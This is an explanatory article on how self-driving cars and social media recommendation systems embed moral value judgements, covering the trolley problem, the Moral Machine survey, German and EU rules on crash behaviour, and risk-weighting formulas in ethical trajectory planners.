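# Moral judgement calls in self-driving cars and content recommendation systems

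## How cars and feeds come to make moral choices

In a self-driving car, hardware and software called an automated driving system (ADS) do all the driving under stated conditions, such as within one mapped city. In a social media feed, software called a recommender system picks and orders the posts or videos that a user scrolls through. Both systems make choices that affect people's safety or wellbeing, without a person approving each one. Their makers settle these choices beforehand, largely by setting numbers, such as how much a minute of delay counts against a small chance of a crash, or how much a reply counts relative to a like.

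Machine ethics is the study of how machines make, or should make, choices that matter morally. Its best-known example is the car that cannot avoid a crash and must hit one person or another. Most of the choices are more routine, such as how much space a car leaves between itself and a cyclist, an example given by the Bavarian research institute bidt. A smaller gap raises both the probability of a collision and the expected severity of injury if one happens, so the choice of gap determines how much risk the cyclist bears. A human driver chooses the gap by instinct for one car, while a manufacturer chooses it in advance for every car with the same software.

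In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) use "machine ethics" more narrowly, to mean attempts to give machines explicit moral reasoning. They contrast it with value alignment, which typically uses human feedback to train a machine to behave acceptably without a built-in moral theory.

### Built-in ethics and reasoned ethics

In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), the philosopher James Moor sorted machines into four kinds. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions do people good or harm, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Moor's examples are a cockpit alarm that warns pilots of the ground and a cash machine that pays out the right amount and limits daily withdrawals. An explicit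 ethical agent can identify the ethical information in many situations, work out what ought to happen, and find a resolution when principles conflict. Moor describes this as acting "from" ethics rather than merely according to it. Full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts that are about something).

Moor's term "implicit" covers machines with built-in vices as well as those with built-in virtues. He gives the example of a home computer that a virus causes to send spam.

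Today's cars and feeds are mostly implicit ethical agents. A car's planner, which compares possible paths and picks one, works with quantities such as collision risk, delay and discomfort. It doesn't represent a pedestrian's safety as a moral matter, and it couldn't explain why that safety matters more than avoiding a delay. The engineers had reasons for this priority, but the planner contains only the resulting numbers. Feeds are even further from being explicit ethical agents. The software that ranks posts on X (formerly Twitter) estimates how likely a user is to report a post, but not whether the post is true.

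Moor granted, though, that the difference can be a matter of degree. A planner handles traffic situations that no engineer foresaw and weighs competing considerations in each, which is a fair part of what Moor required of an explicit agent. It falls short in justifying its decisions. Moor thought the best way to judge a machine's ethical competence would be to assess the justifications it gave, and a sum of penalties is a poor justification.

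Moor thought engineers should try to build explicit ethical agents rather than stop at implicit ones. In *Ethics by Design*, Dignum, Baldoni and colleagues (2018) expected machines to need explicit ethical reasoning only when they have had to go outside limits that people set in advance as ethical, or when they have detected a conflict between principles. In traffic, that conflict is always present, since every overtaking manoeuvre sets someone's time against someone's safety. A car can drive without moral reasoning only because its makers have already resolved the conflict and stored the answer as a number.

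### From sensor to steering, and from post to screen

An ADS senses, predicts, plans and acts many times a second. The robotaxi company Waymo's cars sense with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and also use a detailed map, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one neural network that fuses the sensor data quickly and a slower one, trained on images and language, that interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lane beside it is clear, a purely geometric system would drive past, but a signal from the slower network can prompt the car to turn around or take another route. A third component uses the output of both networks to predict what other road users will do and to generate paths for the car. A separate validation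 layer then checks the path, and the car steers, brakes or accelerates.

A recommendation system builds a feed afresh each time a user opens it. X (2026) describes the steps in the notes to its published code. X's system first collects recent posts from accounts the user follows, plus posts by strangers that resemble what the user has responded to before. It removes duplicates, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked. For each remaining post, a neural network predicts the probability of each reaction on a list, such as the user liking it, replying to it, sharing it, blocking its author or reporting it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results, and lowers the scores of posts by authors who would otherwise appear repeatedly. It then sorts the posts by score and checks for spam, gore and similar content. According to JOPR's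 *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code, the system selects 50 posts to show 35, so that enough remain after the final check.

Under the different parts the structure is the same. The system predicts what will follow from each option, puts a value on each outcome, and chooses. In symbols, the score of an option *a* is

score(*a*) = Σ p(*o* | *a*) × v(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, p is the probability of an outcome if the system takes that option, and v is its value. Data can supply p. It cannot supply v on its own.

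The value of v, the number of seconds of delay that the makers treat as equal to one collision, can determine whether a car overtakes. In an example with invented numbers, a car is behind a cyclist on a narrow road. Overtaking now saves 20 seconds and carries a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the cyclist, while hanging back carries a chance of one in ten million. Overtaking scores better if v is less than about 22 million seconds (257 days), and waiting scores better if v is higher. Better sensors would make the two probability estimates more accurate but would not change v.

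Baum and Slavkovik divide the valuing and choosing further into three stages. Moral evaluation identifies the morally relevant features of each option and rates the option on them. Moral assessment sorts the options into permissible and impermissible. Moral decision picks one of the permissible options and carries it out. Their example is a moderation system deciding whether to remove "Napalm Girl", the famous photograph of a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War. Suppose removal gets 3 points, leaving the picture up gets 4, and any option above zero is permissible. Then both options are permissible and the picture stays. If the minimum were 4 points, removal would be impermissible. If the designers had given more points to shielding young users, the same picture might be removed.

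### Four places where values get in

Value judgements enter self-driving cars and recommendation systems through the objective and its weights, the hard limits, the thresholds for acting, and the data the systems learn from.

The objective lists the things that count, and the weights set how much each counts relative to the others. When a delivery van blocks a lane, a car's weights determine how long it waits before edging out towards oncoming traffic. X published its feed's working weights in August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a report for the Russian site SecurityLab, lists 0.5 for a predicted like and 5 for a predicted reply, so a likely reply raised a post's score ten times as much as an equally likely like. Omissions from the objective matter just as much. If a car's objective has no entry for frightening a pedestrian by passing close, the fright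 has no effect on how the car scores that manoeuvre.

A hard limit rules out an option whatever its score. For example, a car must not run a red light, however much time that would save. Waymo's validation layer enforces such limits by checking every proposed path against physical constraints and traffic law. X's feed drops any post more than 48 hours old. Whoever set that limit decided that freshness was worth the loss of useful older posts, so a good explanation of the news posted on Monday cannot reach anyone through the feed on Thursday.

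Cars and feeds act on predictions that are only probabilities, so they need thresholds for when to act. A shape at the kerb at dusk may be a child or a rubbish bag. If a car brakes hard at a 1 per cent chance of a child, it will brake for many rubbish bags, jolting its passengers and sometimes getting hit from behind, but if it waits for 30 per cent, it will brake too late for some children. Feeds have the same problem with spam. Antipov found a label in X's code named "Spam High Recall". Recall is the share of spam that a filter catches, and the usual way to raise it is to act on weaker evidence, which also catches more innocent posts. X stops recommending posts with that label to people who don't follow the author, though followers may still see them. Requiring stronger evidence would spare more innocent authors but let more spam through.

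Data is the least visible of the four. Waymo writes that in earlier years it relied heavily on recordings of high-quality human driving. The miles its cars have driven on their own now far exceed those recordings. A car that learns from human drivers learns how much room they leave when passing a cyclist, and someone had to decide which drivers were good enough to copy. X's network learns from what each user has liked, replied to and shared. These actions reflect revealed preferences (what people's behaviour suggests they want), which can differ from stated preferences (what they say they want). If a user stops at every video of strangers arguing, the system learns to show him more of them, even if he wishes he didn't stop to watch.

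### When the weights are no longer written down

The weights described so far are numbers that an engineer could look up, but a pure end-to-end system may have no such numbers. A single neural network turns raw camera images into steering commands with no hand-written steps in between, and training adjusts the whole network at once.

Engineers have good reasons to move in this direction. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov argues that nobody can "enumerate a set of variables that are sufficient to be a good driver". A hand-coded description of a nearby vehicle stores some details that hardly matter and discards others that might be crucial. Waymo now prefers fewer, larger models and wants to determine what is relevant from data instead of "brittle human priors". This is sensible for accuracy, but Baum and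 Slavkovik's moral evaluation also begins with the question of what is relevant, and in such a system training determines the answer.

Developers still make value judgements, but they make them earlier, during training. Waymo trains its driving model partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model acts in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties for what it does. The size of each penalty is a weight that the company sets and the car does not store. Waymo also runs a second AI system, the Critic, which searches driving records for behaviour that people have defined as undesirable, from breaches of traffic law to uncomfortable braking.

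When a car follows a written formula, an investigator can find in the code how much delay it will accept to reduce the risk to a cyclist. With a learned planner, the investigator has to infer this from the car's behaviour, for example by running thousands of nearly identical simulated scenes and noting where the car switches from waiting to overtaking. The trade-off may change on a wet road or behind a child's bicycle, for reasons nobody chose, and there may be no single rate to find.

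Waymo rejects a purely end-to-end system because it is hard to understand how one reaches its decisions. It trains its own system end to end but keeps some readable parts in the middle, such as a list of the objects around the car, and adds the validation layer on top. This design makes the hard limits visible, but it makes the trade-offs within those limits much less visible. Most ordinary choices about risk are trade-offs of this kind, since a wide pass and a tight pass of the same cyclist can both be legal.

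X's feed ranking is partly learned and partly set by people. The company says it has removed every hand-engineered feature, so that a neural network alone predicts how users will react. The weights on those predictions are still in a written list that people at X edit, so any figure for a feed needs a date. Peter Mick, a user who read the code, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the penalty for a predicted tap on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in early December.

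A published list of weights shows only some of the values that shape a feed. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher who commented on an earlier release in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, found the learned system less transparent than it looked. Wiedemann said older versions of the code had openly shown preferences for posts by Elon Musk, X's owner. The August release partly addressed Wiedemann's complaint by publishing the weights. But if the network has learned a bias from past behaviour, that bias enters through the probabilities, and no list of weights will show it. Baum and Slavkovik worry more generally that training a machine on people's preferences only moves the moral weighing somewhere harder to see.

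Three questions follow for both cars and feeds. The first is how the systems in use make these choices, and answering it takes crash records, audits and experiments as well as published code. The second is what standard the choices should meet. A car might have to match the average driver or a careful one, and a feed might be judged by what users click on, what they say they want, or the interests of people who never open it. The third is who is responsible for the choices and the harm they do. Dignum and colleagues insist that accountability stays with the humans who design, deploy or use the machine. This principle is easiest to apply when a person set the weight by hand. If the weight emerged from training, there may be no one who seems fairly to blame for an injury, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

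## Choosing whom to endanger when a crash cannot be avoided

The scenario of a car that must hit one person or another comes from the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments about killing some people to save others. In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a runaway tram whose driver cannot stop it but can choose between two tracks. Five workmen are on one track and one is on the other, and the tram will kill everyone on the track it takes. Foot was writing about abortion, and she used the tram to help test the principle that duties not to harm people are stronger than duties to help them. The driver will kill someone on either track, so both options break the stronger duty. Foot thought the driver could in that case choose the track with fewer people.

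About ten years later another philosopher, Judith Jarvis Thomson, gave the problem its name and made it harder. In Thomson's version a bystander can switch the trolley to the other track. A bystander who does nothing lets five people die but does not kill them, so by Foot's principle the bystander should not touch the switch. Thomson supposed that most people would allow the bystander to turn the trolley anyway. Yet it seems wrong to push a fat man off a bridge to stop the trolley, though this too would kill one person and save five. Foot and Thomson took such verdicts as given and sought to explain why they differ.

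The German lawyer Josef Kohler had already described a version with a car in 1915. He imagined a driver who cannot stop in time but can still steer, with people straight ahead, to the left and to the right. He thought a court should not punish the driver for killing whoever the car hit. Kohler's driver has only a moment to react and is judged after the crash, whereas a car manufacturer has time to decide before any crash happens.

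### Approving of a car and wanting to ride in it

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked 1,928 people in the United States what they wanted a self-driving car to do when a crash cannot be avoided. They ran six online surveys between June and November 2015, recruiting 182 to 451 people for each through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the typical scenario, a car is about to hit several pedestrians, and swerving would save them but kill the passenger.

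In the first survey, 76 per cent of respondents thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval fell to 23 per cent when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian. It also fell when people imagined a family member in the car, but on average they still rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the scale.

The same people were less willing to buy a car that minimised deaths than one that protected its passengers at all costs. On a scale of 1 to 100, their median likelihood of buying was 19 for the first and 50 for the second. Another survey gave participants 100 points to divide among algorithms. An algorithm that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a choice for other people's cars, but 33 when participants were choosing a car for themselves.

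Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Participants agreed that everyone would be better off if all cars minimised deaths, but each person is safer in a car that puts its passengers first. The usual remedy is a law that binds everybody, but participants disliked that too. Their median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. The law might therefore cause more deaths than it prevented. It could save few people, because crashes that force a choice between passenger and pedestrians are rare, while a delay in adopting safer cars would lead to deaths in crashes of every kind.

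This warning rests on what people said about a product that nobody could yet buy. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) advises against drawing early conclusions from such surveys, and Bonnefon and colleagues describe their result as public feeling at the start of a new issue, which may not last. The warning also assumes that the passenger chooses the car, but someone who hails a robotaxi accepts the company's settings.

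### Forty million choices

The Moral Machine was a much larger survey, presented as an online game. Edmond Awad and colleagues showed each visitor a series of unavoidable crashes and asked whether it was preferable for the car to stay on course or swerve, given who would be harmed in each case. The scenarios varied nine factors, including whether the potential victims were humans or pets, their sex, age, fitness and social status, how many were at risk, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. By 2018, about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.6 million choices.

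According to Robohub's *How should autonomous vehicles be programmed*, the strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over other animals, many people over few, and the young over the old. Preferences for sparing women and for sparing pedestrians were weak. Participants' own age, sex and income never reversed a preference. Countries fell into three clusters, which the researchers called Western, Eastern and Southern. In the Eastern cluster, which includes many Asian countries, people favoured the young less strongly.

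Many similar surveys have found that most people want a car to save five people even if one other person dies, so that result looks reliable. The result about age is harder to interpret. The game had no option for saying that age should make no difference, so people who think a car should ignore age still had to choose between the child and the pensioner. The data show whom people would save if they had to choose, but those people may not want cars to consider age at all.

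The sample is another problem. LaCroix (2022) points out in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that people in countries with easy internet access were bound to be overrepresented.

### Objections to designing cars around dilemmas

LaCroix objects mainly to how researchers used the answers. Awad described the original aim as purely descriptive, but three members of the team also proposed using the data to automate such decisions by a kind of vote. Other researchers have tested their own models of moral judgement against the Moral Machine data. This turns the survey into a benchmark, which in machine learning means a set of data plus a measure of how well a system does on it. Benchmarks make sense for image recognition, because whether a photograph shows a cat is a matter of fact. In the Moral Machine, the "correct" answer is whatever most people chose, so a high score shows only that a system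 agrees with the majority, which may be wrong.

LaCroix also thinks that researchers who use these cases to discover a verdict misunderstand what thought experiments are for. Foot and Thomson already had their verdicts and used the cases to look for principles that would explain them.

Dilemmas also leave out uncertainty, which is most of what makes an emergency hard. In the 2015 surveys, swerving was certain to save the pedestrians and kill the passenger, a simplification that Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge. On a real road, the passenger might survive, or the car might hit the pedestrians anyway. Bonnefon and colleagues mention a car that can avoid a motorcycle by swerving into a wall, where the passenger is more likely to survive hitting the wall than the rider is to survive being hit by the car. An engineer facing that case has to compare two risks, and a survey about one certain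 death against ten does not show how.

A car also cannot detect many of the characteristics that the Moral Machine varied. LaCroix recalls the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle in the road in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 when a self-driving car killed her. The car had kept changing its classification of what was in front of it. Software has improved a great deal since then, and a camera can often distinguish a child from an adult, but a doctor on the way home looks like anyone else. Estimating how badly a collision would injure each of two people is also much harder than recognising that they are people.

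Finally, crashes that force this choice are rare, so even a perfect way of making it would save few lives. LaCroix notes that their rarity also makes the choice hard to teach to a system that learns from examples, because its training data will contain hardly any such crashes.

### A car without a rule still does something

Manufacturers still cannot ignore the question. Bonnefon and colleagues argue that with millions of driverless cars on the road, even very unlikely events will happen, and LaCroix agrees that a car needs some response to unavoidable harm, however rare.

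Engineers who write no rules for dilemmas and program the car to brake hard and stay in its lane have still set a policy about whom to endanger, because the car will hit whoever is in the lane, whether that is one person or five. This may be a good policy, since it is predictable and keeps the car off the pavement. A car whose planner scores paths still does so in an emergency, with fewer paths to choose from. How far it protects its passenger over a pedestrian then depends on numbers that engineers chose, or that training produced, for ordinary traffic.

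The objections are therefore strong against using dilemmas to set the weights, but much weaker against using them to test what the weights do. Engineers can include unavoidable crashes in their simulated tests and check whether the car's choice changes when the pedestrians are children or when there is a second passenger. LaCroix accepts that dilemmas have some proper uses in machine ethics. Surveys are also useful as evidence of what the public will tolerate. Bonnefon and colleagues expect these crashes to influence public opinion far more than their number would justify, because of their emotional force.

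### What German and EU law have settled

Germany legislated first. In 2017 the transport minister's Ethics Commission, which included lawyers and philosophers, published rules for automated driving. One puts human life above animals and property. Another is that a genuine choice between one life and another depends on the particular situation, so no one can standardise it or program it in a way that is beyond ethical question. A third forbids distinguishing between potential victims by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.

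Germany's parliament put much of this into the Autonomous Driving Act of 2021, which kept the federal government's draft almost unchanged. *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021), the draft, requires a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce damage. If some damage is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority. If the car will endanger someone's life whatever it does, the system must not give any further weight to personal characteristics. The government explained that it preferred general rules because any attempt to judge specific dilemmas in advance would leave gaps.

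The three strongest preferences in the Moral Machine experiment were for sparing humans over other animals, many people over few, and the young over the old. German law matches the first, has no rule on the second, and forbids acting on the third.

The act also left open whether a car may put its own passengers first. A Mercedes representative had said that the company's self-driving cars would do so. A German decree of June 2022 ruled this out. Under the decree, a car that can protect its occupants only by endangering other people must not give those people's protection lower priority.

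Six weeks later the EU adopted both principles in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. The relevant passages are in Annex II:

- Under point 2.1.1.1, when a risk to human life is unavoidable, the driving system "shall not provide for any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics".
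- Under point 2.1.1.2, the system must not subordinate the protection of people outside the vehicle to that of people inside it.
- Under point 2.1.2, the strategy for avoiding or softening a collision "should" take account of how vulnerable the road users are.

These points remain in force. In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) changed several definitions and added an Annex V on automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself, but left Annex II unchanged. Annex V limits these cars to 30 km/h while parking themselves and requires them to avoid every collision with anyone crossing or standing in their path. A car moving that slowly can nearly always stop in time, so the regulators could require it to avoid the crash instead of regulating whom it may endanger. The same requirement on fast roads would amount to a ban on self-driving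 cars there.

Other places have not legislated on the question. Arizona's 2021 driverless-car law requires that, if a car's driving system fails, the car reach a state that reduces the risk of a crash, but the law does not address choices between victims.

### Whether the rules fit together

The EU's ban on using personal characteristics can conflict with its advice about vulnerability. A frail pedestrian of 80 is more likely to die than a healthy one of 30 if a car hits them at the same speed. Protecting the older pedestrian for this reason takes vulnerability into account, but it also treats two people differently because of age.

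The rules are consistent if "vulnerability" means how exposed someone is as a road user, so that a cyclist counts as more vulnerable than a van driver whatever their ages. On another reading, a car could use age to estimate how likely a collision is to kill someone, but not to decide how much that death matters. This would allow more protection for the frail, but it is hard to reconcile with a ban on "any weighting". It is unclear from the text which reading is intended. The ban is worded with "shall" and the vulnerability rule only with "should", which suggests that the ban prevails if they conflict.

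On either reading, a car may still slow down near children because children run into the road. Age helps predict what will happen there, and the ban applies only once a risk to life is unavoidable.

The rule about passengers forbids ranking people outside the car below those inside, but it does not forbid ranking them above. A car that always sacrificed its passenger would therefore comply with that rule, although Annex II elsewhere requires the car to minimise risks to its occupants as well as to other road users. The German Ethics Commission would have objected to such a car, because it held that nobody has a duty to sacrifice themselves for others.

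The rule clearly outlaws a car that protects its passengers regardless of the harm to others, which is the kind that participants surveyed by Bonnefon and colleagues preferred to buy. It is uncertain whether this will put people off driverless cars, but there is some reason to doubt it. When the German government estimated the costs of its bill, it assumed that businesses would run these vehicles and that private citizens would not keep them in the foreseeable future. A business may worry about losing passengers, but it does not have a private buyer's motive of protecting their own family.

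Enforcement is a harder problem. Both the German and the EU rules forbid a system to "provide for" a weighting, and that wording fits a planner with a written list of penalties. A learned planner may favour children over adults because the human drivers in its training data did, even though nobody designed it to. Whether that breaks the rule is unclear, and an inspector could detect the preference only from the car's behaviour. The German bill gives inspectors some evidence by requiring the car's keeper to store driving data from accidents, near-accidents and unplanned swerves.

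### Whether numbers may count

The largest gap is that neither the German act nor the EU regulation settles whether a car may hit one person to avoid hitting five. The ban on weighting people by personal characteristics does not apply, because being one of five people is not a personal characteristic. A lawyer could read the EU's instruction to minimise risks as an order to steer towards the smaller group, but the regulation does not mention groups.

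The German Ethics Commission could not agree on how cars should choose whom to endanger. It forbade "offsetting" victims against one another, but said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The ban comes from German constitutional law, which makes human dignity inviolable. In a case about shooting down hijacked aircraft, the Federal Constitutional Court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this would treat them as mere instruments. Most German legal scholars conclude that the law does not permit adding lives together.

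The argument for counting lives is based on what people would choose before knowing which position they will be in. Six people might face a crash of five against one, each equally likely to be in any of the six positions. If the car always spares the larger group, each person has a 1 in 6 chance of dying. If it picks a group at random, the chance is 1 in 2. If it always stays on course and the five are in front of it, the chance is 5 in 6. All six would choose the first rule for their own sake. Unlike shooting down a plane with known passengers on board, this rule does not single anyone out. The Ethics Commission thought this reasoning might justify such programming, provided that it lowered the risk to every road user equally.

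That condition is difficult to meet because people are not equally likely to be in each position. Someone who cycles to work alone will usually be in the smaller group, and a bus passenger in the larger one. A rule that always favoured the larger group would lower the bus passenger's risk and could raise the cyclist's, so the cyclist would have no selfish reason to accept it. A person sitting outside a café has even less reason to accept it, because they took no part in the traffic. The Ethics Commission addressed that case separately and held that those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people.

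Even if numbers may count, someone has to decide whether to count the people hit or the expected deaths. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car must hit either a van carrying three people, each with a 10 per cent chance of dying, or a cyclist with a 60 per cent chance. Minimising the number of people hit would mean hitting the cyclist. But that would cause 0.6 deaths on average, compared with 0.3 for the van, so minimising expected deaths would mean hitting the van. Expected deaths are the more defensible measure, because a head count ignores the protection that the van's steel and airbags give the people inside. This measure also fits the EU's advice about vulnerability. A planner can make the same comparison in ordinary traffic, long before a crash becomes unavoidable.

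## How a driverless car shares out risk in ordinary traffic

A car is driving with a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving right puts the cyclist in more danger, while moving left endangers the car's own passenger, because a car fares worse than a truck in a collision. There will almost certainly be no crash, but each position the car could take in the lane divides the risk differently. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, uses this scene to shift attention from the trolley problem to the distribution of risk.

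The ethics of risk is the branch of philosophy concerned with when one person may expose another to a chance of harm, and how large that chance may be. A flat ban on endangering others would rule out driving, because every moving car endangers someone. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, in which a robot that accepts only perfectly safe paths through a crowd finds none and stands still. Some risk has to be acceptable, but that does not settle how much, or for whom.

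A car's speed past a row of parked cars also moves risk from one person to another. Suppose a child steps out 12 metres ahead, and the car starts braking half a second later at 7 metres per second squared. From 30 km/h, it stops about 3 metres short of the child. From 50 km/h, it hits the child at about 40 km/h. The slower speed adds roughly five seconds per 100 metres to the passenger's trip, whether or not a child steps out.

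A car that waits for a long gap before turning across oncoming traffic makes the turn safer for oncoming drivers but delays its passenger and the cars behind. An impatient driver behind may swing round it or run into the back of it.

### From many possible paths to one

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that does this accounting explicitly, and published the code. It starts from a route along the lane and generates many candidate paths for the next two seconds, which end at different speeds and different distances to the side of the route. The planner repeats this ten times a second, so the car follows each chosen path for only a tenth of a second before a new one replaces it.

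For every path, the planner then estimates the probability of hitting each road user it has detected. A neural network predicts where that person or vehicle will be at each moment, as a two-dimensional bell curve around the most likely position. The planner takes the share of the curve that falls inside its own car's outline as the collision probability.

Next comes harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate depends mainly on how abruptly the crash would change a road user's speed. For road user 1 in a collision with road user 2, that change is

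Δv₁ = m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) × √(v₁² + v₂² − 2v₁v₂ cos α),

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. If a car of 1,500 kg at 50 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle and is riding at 18 km/h, the cyclist's speed changes by about 30 km/h and the car's by less than 2. The planner turns this into harm with

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c₂)).

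The researchers fitted the constants to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and people without that protection. The constant c₂ depends on which part of a vehicle is hit. H is the probability that the crash causes at least a serious injury, defined as grade 3 or above on a standard medical scale. The calculation does not use age or sex, in keeping with the German and EU bans on weighing people by such traits.

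The risk to each road user at each moment is R = p × H, where p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm it would cause. For each path, the planner keeps each road user's highest risk over the two seconds, because adding up the risks from every moment would count the same crash many times. This gives each path a list of risks, one for the car's occupants and one for each other road user, which the planner has to reduce to a single number.

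### Five principles in one sum

Geisslinger and colleagues use five principles, on the ground that no single one gives acceptable results everywhere. Four of them are terms in a sum. The simplest is least total risk, which they call the Bayes principle. With n road users, it is the average

B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n.

A car that only minimises average risk can put all the danger on one person. Geisslinger gives an example with two people and two options. In the first option, one person has a 50 per cent chance of the greatest possible harm, rated 1, and the other has no risk. In the second, each has a 50 per cent chance of harm rated 0.6. The first option has the lower average risk, though many people would choose the second.

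Equal treatment counters this by adding a cost for differences between people's risks. It takes the average gap over all pairs:

E = Σ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (n(n − 1)/2).

This equality term also has a defect. Used alone, it would rank an outcome in which two people are both certain to suffer the greatest harm above one in which the first person runs a tiny risk and the second runs none, because the risks are equal only in the first outcome.

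Priority for the worst-off comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought that a society should judge its basic institutions by how they treat the people who do worst under them. The planner's version is

M = (largest Hᵢ)^γ, with γ at least 1.

This term contains harm but no probability, so the planner penalises a path for the worst injury that could happen on it, however unlikely. The exponent γ scales the term down because harm values are much larger than risk values.

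Responsibility works as a discount. Each road user gets a number rᵢ, from 0 up to just under 1, for how far they are to blame for the danger, and the term is

F = Σ rᵢRᵢ.

The planner works out where each road user could legally go in the next moments. If a collision could happen only outside that area, say because a cyclist has cut across a red light, the cyclist bears responsibility for it. Motor vehicles carry a small r at all times because they bring most of the danger to the road. The risk cost of a path is then

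w₁B + w₂E + w₃M − w₁F,

and the planner adds costs for discomfort and for lost time before it picks the cheapest path.

The planner applies the fifth principle, maximum acceptable risk, before any of this adding up. If at least one path stays below a risk cap, it discards every path that exceeds the cap. If none does, it ignores comfort and time and minimises risk alone. Geisslinger gives the example of a car stuck behind a slow scooter, facing heavy oncoming traffic. Without a cap, the car overtakes, because the penalty for driving below its target speed eventually outweighs the danger. It stays behind the scooter when the cap is set at one in ten million.

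Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, objected that some of these principles had been taken out of context and that they can directly conflict. The first objection is fair for Rawls, who meant his principle for constitutions and economies rather than for where a car drives in its lane. The second is less damaging, because a weighted sum is a way of handling conflict. But the moral balance then depends mostly on the weights, which don't come from any philosophical theory.

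### Passing a cyclist

An invented example shows how much the car's choice depends on the weights. A car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-way road, with one other driver nearby. The car can pass close, pass wide by moving into the oncoming lane, or wait behind. The figures are expected harm in millionths, so 2.0 could mean a four-in-a-million chance of a crash with a harm of 0.5.

| | Cyclist | Passenger | Other driver | Total | Delay |
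|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pass | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.2 | none |
| Wide pass | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.3 | none |
| Wait | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 12 seconds |

The close pass has a slightly lower total risk than the wide one, 2.2 against 2.3. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off would prefer the wide pass, because its largest individual risk is 0.9, compared with 2.0 in the close pass. The wide pass also distributes risk more equally, with an average gap between two people of about 0.27, compared with about 1.27 in the close pass.

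Waiting is best by all three measures, but it takes 12 seconds. It reduces expected harm by 0.7 millionths compared with the close pass. If the decision is based on total risk, the car should wait when the greatest possible harm to one person counts for more than about 17 million seconds of delay, or 198 days. If the decision is based only on the risk to whoever is worst off, the alternative to waiting is the wide pass, and waiting lowers the largest risk by 0.3 millionths. The break-even point then rises to 40 million seconds, or about 463 days. So, contrary to what most people would expect, a planner that gives priority to the worst-off can have a higher threshold for waiting than one that adds everyone's risk together.

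A cap on each person's risk could decide what the car does without assigning a value to time. A cap of one millionth rules out the close pass. A cap of 0.7 millionths also rules out the wide pass, so the car waits, however long that takes. At 0.5 millionths, even waiting exceeds the cap, so the planner falls back on minimising risk.

The table gives risks, whereas the planner's worst-off term counts how severe the harm from a collision would be, but not how likely the collision is. A cyclist hit at a given speed suffers about the same injury whether the planned gap was one metre or two, so the term depends mostly on speed and barely on the gap. The worst-off principle would produce wide passes only if it were applied to risk.

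Designers must also choose whose 12 seconds to count. If six cars are queuing behind, waiting delays their drivers too, and a planner that counts only its own passenger's delay leaves them out. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) gives each party's priorities an adjustable weight and adds a term that discourages leaving anyone out entirely. The framework runs on top of an existing planner. In an overtaking scene, it showed tensions between obeying the rules, getting ahead and keeping the ride comfortable.

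### What happened in 2,000 simulated scenes

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard one, which had no risk term. All three drove through 2,000 scenes from CommonRoad, a public collection for testing planners. Some scenes are recordings of real traffic and others are hand-made to be difficult. With its principles weighted equally, the ethical planner moved risk from vulnerable road users (those without a vehicle's protection, such as pedestrians and cyclists) to the car. But in the crashes that occurred, it did about as much harm to others as the selfish planner.

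Geisslinger later repeated the test with weights from an online survey in which 247 people, mostly young German men, chose between ways of dividing risk between two strangers. On average, their answers gave 53 per cent of the weight to minimising total risk, 35 per cent to protecting the worst-off and 12 per cent to equality. The table shows the total harm from all simulated crashes, with vulnerable road users also included under "others".

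| Planner | Own car | Others | Vulnerable road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Ethical, survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
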